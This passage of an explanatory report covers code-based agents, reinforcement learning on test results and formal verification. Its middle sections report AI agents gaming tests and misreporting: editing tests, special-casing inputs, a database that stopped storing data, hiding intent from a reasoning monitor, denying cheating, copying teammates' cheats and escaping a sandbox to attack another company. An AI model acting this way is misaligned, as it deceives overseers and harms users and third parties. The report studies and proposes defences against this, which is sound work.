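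These results support the use of recorded observations more clearly than they support any form of model. An agent can also check a prose description against these observations, much as Berman's system checked its English rules. But code helps most when the state is partly hidden and the route is long.

All of these scores come from the public games, which the organisers describe as an easier demonstration set. They keep other games back to test how well agents generalise. Several of the language models were also released after the public games, so their training data may have included those games. The scores don't measure whether a model that fits a game would capture anything in the physical world.

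### Programs as actions

An agent can also use a program to act. Fu and colleagues describe generated programs that control robots, operate computer interfaces and call software tools. They warn against confusing these programs with what the programs act on, since the physical state of the world and a person's intentions are not code.

An early example was Code as Policies, which researchers at Google introduced in 2022. A language model turned an instruction such as "put the blocks in a line" into a Python program for a robot. The program called existing functions to find the blocks and move the arm, and used arithmetic to calculate where the blocks should go. Even if the arithmetic was exact, the robot could drop a block, and the program would continue as if the block were in place unless it checked the block's position again.

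When a language model acts on software, the usual alternative to writing a program is a structured tool call. The model names one tool and supplies its inputs in a fixed format, other software runs the tool, and the model reads the result before making its next call. CodeAct (2024) let the model write Python instead. Its developers tested 17 language models and found that code raised the success rate by up to about 20 percentage points on tasks that needed several tools.

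The advantage is easy to see in a small example. Suppose a user wants the cheapest train from Leeds to York in the first half of the week:

```python
days = ["Mon", "Tue", "Wed"]
fares = {day: fare("Leeds", "York", day) for day in days}
cheapest = min(fares, key=fares.get)
book("Leeds", "York", cheapest)
```

With structured calls, the model would fetch three fares, compare them itself, and then make a fourth call to book. The program makes all four calls in a single run, and the interpreter compares the fares.

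If there is no train on Tuesday and `fare` returns an empty value, Python can't compare that value with a number and raises a type error before the program books anything. The booking service may also reject the call because the user's card has expired. Both failures produce a message that the agent can act on.

Other failures produce no error message. If `fare` returns text instead of numbers, Python compares the fares alphabetically and places "12.00" before "9.50", because 1 comes before 9. The program then books the more expensive train and finishes normally. Even with the right comparison, it may book a valid ticket for Monday for someone who has to be in York for a meeting on Wednesday.

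A model that made structured calls would have received the three fares before booking and could have caught the mistake. The program books before the model can check the fares. A programmer can reduce this risk by letting code collect and compare the fares but requiring a separate call, or the user's approval, for the purchase.

A 2026 comparison by Fox and colleagues suggests that code is especially useful for collecting and comparing information. They gave GPT-5.5 the same game log with different tools. It scored 23.1 when it could only read files and 27.2 when it could also search them for patterns. Adding Python raised the score to 38.3, and adding tools for writing and editing files raised it to 41.2. The agent submitted its moves in the same form throughout, so the gain came from analysing the log and planning in code.

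Acting in batches also saves money. PRO-LONG can submit up to 20 moves at a time, while Tycho calls the language model before every move. Lehmann and colleagues think this helps explain why PRO-LONG's first pass through the games cost about $1,500 and Tycho's run with Opus 5 cost about $2,990. However, the two also used different language models and action limits.

A world model can make it safer to run moves in batches. Rodionov's agent had access to a program that predicts the result of the next move, makes the move, and cancels the rest of the plan if the actual result differs from the prediction. In the corridor, it would stop as soon as the door failed to open. But this check depends on how the model defines the goal. In sk48, it would have let the agent carry out each long plan almost to the end, because the blocks moved as predicted and only the win failed to appear.

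## Training models on whether their programs pass

When a prediction failed in the game experiments, an agent could rewrite its program, but the language model behind the agent stayed the same. Developers can also use test results to train the model itself. The argument then depends more on its third premise, that observation exposes errors, because training rewards programs whose errors the tests miss.

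### How a test result changes a model

The method is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several programs for a task, and an interpreter runs each one on the task's tests. A program that passes earns a reward, and the training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its network, so that programs like that one become more likely. For a task x and a program p, the reward is

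R(x, p) = 1 if p passes every test for x, and 0 otherwise

Mathematicians call this an indicator function. If the model writes program p with probability π(p), its average reward is

J = Σ π(p) × R(x, p)

which is simply the probability that it writes a passing program. To raise J, the software needs the direction in which to move the weights, written ∇J. Since ∇π(p) equals π(p) × ∇log π(p), that direction is

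∇J = the average of R(x, p) × ∇log π(p) over programs the model writes

Each passing program changes the weights so that the model is more likely to produce that program, while failing programs leave the weights unchanged. Training doesn't require identifying why a program failed.

Training software often subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward before updating the weights. Suppose a model writes eight functions for the "average" request, and the test requires 3 for the list 1, 1, 3, 5, 20. Two functions use the median and pass, and six use the mean and fail. The average reward is 0.25, so each pass scores +0.75 and each failure scores −0.25, and the model becomes more likely to use the median. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, every score would be zero and the weights would not change.

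An interpreter can't run a prose answer, so developers often train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its score as the reward. An answer can raise that score without being right. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, notes that language models tend to agree with their users' views. If a user is sure that the typical value in the list is 5, the second model may score an answer of 5 higher, but a test that requires 3 would still fail a program that returns 5.

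### A model that sets its own problems

This kind of training needs a large supply of tasks with checkable answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both sets the tasks and solves them, and it learns from both roles. There are three kinds of task, each built from a program, an input and an output. For the function that finds the number closest to the mean, they would look like this:

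- In deduction, the model sees the function and the list 1, 1, 3, 5, 20, and must predict the output, 5.
- In abduction, it sees the function and the output 5, and must supply a list that produces it.
- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs, and must write the function.

The interpreter runs each proposed program to confirm that it works and to find the correct output, then checks the solver's answer against that output. The system also tries to set tasks that the solver gets right only some of the time, which makes sense because the solver learns nothing from a batch of answers that all pass or all fail.

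Deduction and abduction test only what the code does, so their tests don't depend on anyone's intentions being specified correctly. If the model writes a sorting function with a bug, the correct answer is still whatever the function outputs. This gives the training strong computational grounding, but it doesn't show whether a program is useful to anyone. Induction has the earlier problem that many different programs can fit the same examples.

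### When the wrong program is easier to reach

Some programs pass without doing what the user intended. They earn a reward of 1, the same as passing programs that do what the user intended, so the reward doesn't steer training toward either kind.

A small calculation shows what can happen. Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a task. It writes a correct program 2% of the time, a wrong program that passes 8% of the time, and a program that fails 90% of the time. Each answer has an adjustable score θ, and its probability is proportional to e^θ. Working out ∇J for this case shows that each score changes at the rate

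probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

At the start the average reward is 0.10. The correct program's score rises at a rate of 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018, and the wrong one's at 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.072. The wrong program gains four times as fast because the model writes it four times as often. If training continues in small steps until 99% of programs pass, the result is:

| Answer | Before training | After training |
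|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 2% | 1.1% |
| Wrong program that passes | 8% | 97.9% |
| Program that fails | 90% | 1.0% |

The pass rate rises from 10% to 99% while the share of correct programs nearly halves. With the first two starting figures swapped, training ends with 97.9% correct programs. The same reward can therefore work well when correct programs are easier to find.

Real models are more complicated, since all their programs depend on the same weights and what they learn on one task can carry over to another. Other training methods also give different results. For example, training the model to imitate all its passing programs equally would keep the original ratio of one correct program to four wrong ones, so about 80% would still be wrong.

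This probably gets worse on harder tasks, because correct programs become rarer while a shortcut that depends only on the tests may be as easy to find as before. In the character-deletion task from Austin and colleagues, all the model's programs would have received the same reward, so training on those tests would never have corrected their shared mistake.

Many of the wrong programs that pass their tests are just unfinished. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed 15 code changes by AI agents for its *Research Update* (2025). The changes that passed all the human-written tests would still have taken a person an estimated 26 minutes on average to make usable.

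Reward hacking is a narrower category. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term when a search selects a program because its bad behaviour improves the score. A timing bug that the tests happen to miss doesn't qualify, but it is reward hacking if an agent removes the safeguards against such bugs to make the program faster and the tests don't catch it. Reward hacking doesn't require deception or an intention to cheat. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for the amount of dust it collects, so it tips dirt onto the floor to sweep it up again.

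### The database that stored nothing

The same group at the University of California, Berkeley, used an agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The new version handled about six times as many requests per second and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped saving the values. The benchmark generated its test values from a predictable pattern, so the program kept only the pattern's starting number (the seed) and recalculated each value on request.

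The agent's program did not store data, but nobody had written down that it had to. Krentsel and colleagues say few people would think to state this requirement, and add "certainly we didn't!" They expect a human expert would have rejected such a program whatever its score, because everyone who works with databases knows they are meant to store data.

The requirements did not say that the database must store what it receives, which the users wanted. Separately, the test values followed a pattern that values in real use do not. Unpredictable test values would probably have been enough to stop this particular shortcut, but they would not have fixed the requirements. Other omissions could matter as much, such as whether the data must survive a crash.

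This agent was revising a program, so the case shows that searching for a higher score can exploit a faulty evaluator even when nobody is training the model. AlphaEvolve exploited faulty evaluators in much the same way. In another case that Krentsel and colleagues list, an optimiser had to balance the load among "experts", which are parts of a neural network. It improved the balance score by sending some experts no work.

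### Tests that no honest program can pass

How often models cheat is hard to measure because honest and dishonest passes look the same. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, solved this by making an honest pass impossible. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version, a single test expected the wrong value, such as 1 for the number closest to the mean of 1, 1, 3, 5, 20. In the other, two tests expected different results for the same input. They told the models to follow the written instructions and to stop and report any faulty test, so a model could pass only by violating those instructions.

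For tasks from real software projects, altered tests were kept only if both the developers' own fix and the unchanged code failed them. The models cheated by changing the tests against instructions or by writing code that handled the tested cases specially. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the project tasks when the tests contained one wrong value, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it cheated on only 2.9%.

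These figures come from tasks where cheating is the only way to pass, so they can't be used to estimate how often the models would cheat on an ordinary task, where an honest solution is available. A model in training is in roughly the same position when it faces a faulty test or a task it can't yet solve.

The same study measured how test results affect models while they work. Letting models submit several times and see which tests had failed raised their average pass rate on the original project tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised their cheating rate on the contradictory versions from 33% to 38%. The models' weights stayed fixed, so these results don't measure the effect of training.

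### Cheating rates in 2026

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and explains that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

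| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But sampling error can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

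Its definition of cheating also includes more than fooling a test. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. Like the database program, the agent achieved the stated goal but caused damage that the goal didn't cover.

Cheating rates on cybersecurity tasks were much higher in the summer of 2026. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included looking up published solutions. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks that July. All five cheated, and most did not acknowledge it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

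None of these studies shows how much of the cheating comes from training on tests, because they all measure finished models. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

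Vaid ran 17 experiments, with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, to test whether cheating spreads when agents see each other's work. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. It could submit correct code that failed the test, report the test, or cheat, which its instructions forbade.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it.

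Agents in teams could read a record of earlier submissions. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The pattern held for every OpenAI model in the study, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The results support two plausible explanations for the copying. Agents may take acceptance as permission, since adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Copying may have stayed that high because the record also shows agents how to pass a test that no correct program passes.

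Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid linked 256 agents in a network, let each see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Some 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a different experiment, agents went on to a second problem within the same conversation. Of those whose first record had shown an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those who started with an empty record.

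The models' weights never changed in these experiments, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The experiments show that when a check accepts one bad program, the effects can extend well beyond that program, at least when other agents can read the result.

### Hidden tests and stronger tests

The simplest way to prevent cheating is to hide the tests. When Zhong and colleagues did this, successful cheating fell almost to zero, partly because a model that can't see a wrong expected value has little chance of producing it. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original tasks. Letting models read but not change the tests restored those scores and stopped the most direct form of cheating, but left others possible.

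Just telling an agent that hidden tests exist may help. *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* (danluu) describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a text-search program against a public benchmark. The program badly overfitted that benchmark until danluu warned the agent about a second, held-back one. The program's performance on the second benchmark then became "ok-ish". This is a single case, but it is consistent with Lorica's advice in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (2026) to keep some test cases out of the agent's working loop. Those cases stay useful only as long as nobody feeds their results back into the loop.

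Another reply is to write stronger tests. Yu and colleagues wrote tests that rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed before, and training on such tests would remove the reward for those errors. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026) describes Jitskit, the Berkeley group's system for writing a database for a particular use. Its adversarial auditor looks for ways a candidate might fail and adds tests for them. Jitskit's databases passed all the tests and beat the best existing product on all 18 configurations, by up to 4.6 times. An ordinary coding agent either exploited the benchmark or produced a database that was 1.3 to 5.4 times slower. Jitskit has other components too, so these results can't be attributed to the auditor alone.

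*AIChilles* (2026) compares a program that an AI system has improved with the human-written original, and searches valid workloads for cases where the new one does worse. Nobody has to list every requirement in advance, because the original program already meets many of them. A database that recalculates its values would fail this comparison once the search tried an unpredictable value.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) deliberately plants shortcuts in the tasks. Software can detect when an agent uses a planted shortcut, without relying on a person's or a model's judgement, but it can't detect the use of other shortcuts.

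### Instructions and a way out

Instructions can change the cheating rate a great deal. Zhong and colleagues compared loose instructions with strict ones that told the model to stop if it found a faulty test. Separately, they gave models a way to end the task and ask for human help. Both comparisons used the contradictory tests:

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Short problems | 92% to 1% | Over 85% to 33% |
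| An option to stop and ask for help | Software projects | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% |

Neither the option to stop nor stricter instructions worked as well for every model and task. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, and stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the project tasks only from 66% to 54%. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests, the strictest warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

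Warnings from other agents reduced cheating in Vaid's teams. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One honest agent's warning about the faulty test reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But when the record already contained an accepted cheat, most agents cheated despite a warning.

### Models that review other models

A reviewing model can look for cheating that the tests miss. In Zhong and colleagues' study, reviewing models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on software projects, where the code is longer and spread over many files.

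Cheating is even harder to find in long records. Meta's HackBench tests whether models can find the exact commands with which research agents cheated. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the benchmark contains 169 records with an average of 264 commands each, and that typically only one command in a record is a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which falls when a model misses cheats or flags legitimate commands. The researchers had inserted most of the cheats themselves, into 128 of the records.

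Even a good reviewer may act too late to prevent more cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one. Removing rejected programs from the record may therefore matter as much as rejecting them.

Reviewers can also miss the same problems the author missed. Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding reviewers provides no new evidence if they all work from the same incomplete requirements. A reviewer who checked the database only against its written requirements would have found nothing wrong.

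Using the reviewer's verdict as part of the reward can also teach a model to hide its cheating. Vaid recounts an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor could detect reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor to the training reward and trained hard against it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in the reasoning. The model could then satisfy the monitor, as it could other judges of prose, without being right.

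Developers can improve the grading. OpenAI lists changes to its grading during reinforcement learning among the improvements behind GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also changed other parts of the training, including the data, so this result doesn't show how much the new grading contributed.

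A machine-checked proof is a stronger check than any of these, but the database could have passed it too if the specification had assumed predictable values and never required the program to store them.

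## Proving a program correct, and stating what correct means

Formal verification replaces tests, which each cover one case, with a machine-checked proof that covers every input the specification allows. The third premise, that checking exposes errors, is most likely to hold here. But the proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which a person or a model also has to write.

### The largest number in a list

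Here is a program that finds the largest number in a list, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Maximum(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m in nums
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |nums| ==> nums[k] <= m
{
  m := nums[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |nums|
    invariant m in nums
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> nums[k] <= m
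  {
    if nums[i] > m { m := nums[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which must be true before the program starts. Here the list must contain at least one number. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition: the result m is in the list, and no item in the list is larger than m. The program takes the first item as m, goes through the rest, and replaces m whenever it finds a larger item. For the list [5, 3, 7], m starts at 5, stays at 5 after the program checks 3, and becomes 7 at the last item.

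The `invariant` lines state what must be true each time the program reaches the top of the loop. They let the verifier reason about the loop without running it:

1. At the start, m is the first item. It is in the list, and it is at least as large as the only item the program has looked at.
2. Suppose the invariants hold before some pass through the loop. If the next item is larger than m, the program makes it the new m, which is then larger than everything before it. If not, m stays as it is and already covers the next item. The invariants hold again either way.
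3. When the loop stops, the program has looked at the whole list, so the last invariant now says that no item is larger than m. That is the postcondition.

The verifier also has to show that the program never reads past the end of the list and that the loop ends, which it does because i goes up by one each time. Since the second step works for any list and any position in it, the proof covers lists of every length.

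Suppose a programmer starts with m = 0 instead of the first item and loops through the whole list. The program still returns 7 for 5, 3, 7, and it gives the right answer for every list that contains a positive number. For −4, −2, it returns 0 instead of −2. A tester who tries only positive numbers won't notice the error. The verifier rejects this version immediately because it can't show that 0 is in the list.

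The proof does not cover empty lists. Dafny rejects any call from other Dafny code unless it can prove that the list is not empty, but a program in another language could still call the compiled version with an empty list.

Dafny uses an automatic solver for most of the logic. In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, someone writes out the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

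### Why Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to rule out this kind of checking. Under the theorem, no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it returns the maximum of a list, or whether it has any other property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack.

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it correctly finds the maximum of a list. Given any program Q, we can build a new program that first runs Q and then returns the maximum of the list it was given. The new program returns the maximum only if Q finishes. A procedure that could recognise every maximum-finding program could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

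But the theorem only rules out a procedure that always gives an answer and is always right. A verifier accepts only the programs it can prove correct, so it may reject a correct program because it couldn't find a proof. If we delete the three invariants from `Maximum`, the program runs exactly as before, but Dafny no longer accepts it. A programmer or a model can then add the missing proof steps. Developers can write the code and its proof together, so they don't need a method that works for every program.

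### What proofs cost

For decades, the main obstacle to proving programs correct was cost. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), seL4, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. That works out at 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for every line of code.

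Kleppmann argues that for most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proofs, partly because users bear the cost of bugs instead of developers. Language models make proofs much cheaper. They also increase the demand for proofs, because they write code that somebody would otherwise have to review. Writing proofs suits them unusually well because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow and the model can try again, so failed attempts do no harm. Kleppmann therefore expects verification to become an ordinary part of software development, and writing the specification to become the hard part.

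Less than a year later, Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI had indeed made verification mainstream. The evidence is a wave of start-ups and interest from people who build the leading coding tools, which doesn't show that ordinary developers prove their code every day. Training data is also becoming easier to get. The Kempner Institute's *Formal Disco* (2026) describes a system in which language models write, repair and extend verified programs. It has produced over 100,000 of them, while people had written relatively few.

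### No crashes at 239 entry points

The biggest demonstration so far came in October 2026 from Anthropic and the start-up Theorem. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs in open-source software by fuzzing. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any crash it. The fuzz tests call each library through one or more entry points.

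Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude turned these tests into proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries. They establish that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Fuzzing could never establish this, because inputs of just eight bytes have 2⁶⁴ possible values, which would take about 585,000 years to test at a million per second.

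The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of Rocq proofs, which Rocq's kernel checked. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the libexpat library that let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory.

The proofs don't show that the libraries do their jobs. A decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, so it would satisfy this specification. The libraries may also have bugs that these entry points never reach. Some programs needed repairs before Claude could prove anything about them, and those proofs don't cover the unrepaired versions that people may still be running. Claude found no proof for some other targets.

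The proofs also apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that is much less common than the x86 design used in most PCs and servers. They assume a fixed amount of memory and a single-threaded program with all its library code built in. OpenNET lists threading, code loaded while the program runs, and hardware malfunctions among the remaining risks.

One big advantage of working on compiled code is that a bug in the compiler can't undermine the proof. The proof relies instead on a formal description of the processor and of Linux, and it doesn't show that this description matches a physical machine. Software outside the proof can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs run on.

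Other teams have since extended the approach. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about an entire x86 program running on Linux. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) went beyond crashes and proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages.

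The Signal work has about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. Lean's kernel checks the proof, but it cannot check whether the specifications and rules are correct. If a specification states the wrong requirement, the kernel will still accept the proof.

### Proving that 0 is the maximum

A tiny program is enough to show the problem. Suppose the specification for the maximum of a list says only that the result must be at least 0:

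```dafny
method Maximum(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

For the list 5, 3, 7, this program returns 0, and Dafny proves it correct because the postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. The example comes from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026). Dafny would also reject the correct program from earlier under this postcondition, since the maximum of −4 and −2 is −2, which is below 0.

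More plausible postconditions can also let wrong programs through:

| Postcondition | A wrong program that satisfies it | Its result for 5, 3, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Always return 0 | 0 |
| The result is in the list | Return the first item | 5 |
| No item is larger than the result | Return the maximum plus one | 8 |
| The result is in the list and no item is larger | None | – |

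The specification in the last row allows only one result for each list, so any program that meets it is correct. Few real requirements are this easy to state precisely, and even the sorting specification in Poesia's lecture took three attempts.

### What "verified" meant on HumanEval

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often verified programs had a real specification. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make ten attempts at each of the 164 short Python tasks in HumanEval, a standard benchmark. They followed a method that Yue Li, Georg Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula described in 2025, in which the model writes the program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and Dafny translates it into Python.

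The verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the separate file meant to hold the specification. On two other sets of tasks, the corresponding shares were 2.7% and 2.3%.

The model was probably copying the worked example in its prompt, which had no postcondition and instead listed the expected results for a few inputs. Dafny assumes these results during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. The verifier still proves that such a program finishes and doesn't read outside a list, but not that its answers are right. When the researchers ran a stricter version of the benchmark's tests, only 1,270 of the 1,640 attempts passed, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs failed.

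Vempaty and colleagues warn that a proof isn't necessarily empty just because the program doesn't refer to a separate definition. A program can have its whole postcondition written inline, as in the first version of `Maximum`, and it would fail their check even though nothing is missing. A program can also pass the check by referring to a definition that any result satisfies. The 1.9% could therefore be too low or too high as a measure of how many proofs established something useful about the results. The true share can't be above 5.3%, because only that many of the accepted programs had any postcondition.

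The researchers' own system requires the reference. They used it to produce Rust programs, then ran hidden tests on the programs in which every part had a proof. On one set of tasks, 124 of 1,080 such programs failed (11.48%), and on another, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%). Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, but the translation from Dafny to Rust or the tests themselves could also be at fault, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

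### Mistakes that disappear in translation

Most people will state what they want in ordinary language, so a person or a machine has to translate it into logic. Researchers call the machine version autoformalisation. A small slip, such as changing the order of "some" and "every", can ruin the translation. "Some item is at least as large as every item" describes a maximum, but "for every item, some item is at least as large" is true of any list, because each item is at least as large as itself. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows the same slip in a theorem about continuous functions. Lean accepts both versions as well-formed and both can be proved, so you can't tell from a finished proof which one the translator wrote.

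Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested what happens when the prose contains a mistake. In one example, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5, or 45. The researchers changed the 45 to 51 and asked for a Lean version of the step. A faithful translation would be a false statement. But Kimina, a model trained for this kind of translation, declared x to be a natural number. No natural power of 3 equals 5, so the premise is impossible, and anything follows from an impossible premise. Lean can therefore prove that 3ˣ⁺² = 51 from that premise. When the step had the correct value, 45, Kimina had correctly let x be any real number.

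To build the benchmark, the researchers take correct steps, alter them to make them wrong, and have an automatic prover try to prove or refute each step's translation into Lean. If the translation of a wrong step can be proved, the translator has changed the step's meaning, and nobody has to read the Lean to find this out. The method misses other failures, since a system that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every wrong one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

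All four specialised translation models in the study often corrected mistakes silently, and the ones that handled correct steps best did so most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did so much less often. This is a serious problem for checking a chain of thought by translating it into Lean, because the check is meant to find those mistakes.

*LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, points to one reason a formal statement can differ from what its writer meant. Experts found that the system had handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns), which left two matrices whose sizes didn't allow multiplication. Lean rejects such a statement as meaningless, so the system kept revising it until Lean accepted it. This fixed the student's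 mistake, although the system was instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

### How often the translation is right

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the gap between Lean that compiles and Lean that says the right thing. They took 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks and gave them to an agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and see the compiler's error messages. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% also satisfied two language models acting as judges. (Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, quote 89.5% and 60.5% for the same agent, probably from an earlier version of the paper.)

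The judges were somewhat too strict. People who reviewed the 67 rejected translations found 13 of them faithful, while an expert disagreed with about 4% of a sample of accepted ones. Correcting for both errors gives a faithful share of roughly 61%, so the gap is real. Most of the agent's improvement in compiling came from the compiler's error messages, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled were not accepted as faithful. This would be expected if the agent, like the system for students, sometimes got a translation to compile in Lean by changing the statement.

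Newer models do far better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of the translations it had written itself without tools. A closer review classed only 4 of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations as real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly judging its own translations, but the improvement over GPT-5.2 is too large for that to explain. For textbook mathematics, translation may soon stop being the main problem.

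Real software is harder to specify, because the specification has to match particular code rather than a well-known theorem. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests how well models describe eleven real systems in formal languages such as TLA⁺, which engineers use to check designs where many things happen at once. One is Etcd, whose 2,159 lines of Go code keep several computers in agreement by a method called Raft.

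The benchmark first checks that the description is well formed and that it runs. To compare the description with the real system, the benchmark records the system at work and cuts the record into short pieces. It then starts the description in the state before each action and checks that the description reaches the state after. Finally, it tests properties that experts have written, such as that two processes never hold the same lock. According to *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), leading models scored close to 100% for form but averaged about 46% for agreement with the real system and 41% for the experts' properties.

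The failures are easy to miss when reading. Tolmach and Klaus report that when Claude had to describe Etcd, it produced roughly the specification printed in the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check of form but had little to do with Etcd's code. Claude's description of ZooKeeper, a system in which computers elect a leader, kept every vote received in a set. The real code replaces a computer's old vote when a new one arrives, so the description went on counting votes that no longer existed. Proofs about that description would not show whether ZooKeeper elects the right leader.

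### Testing the specification

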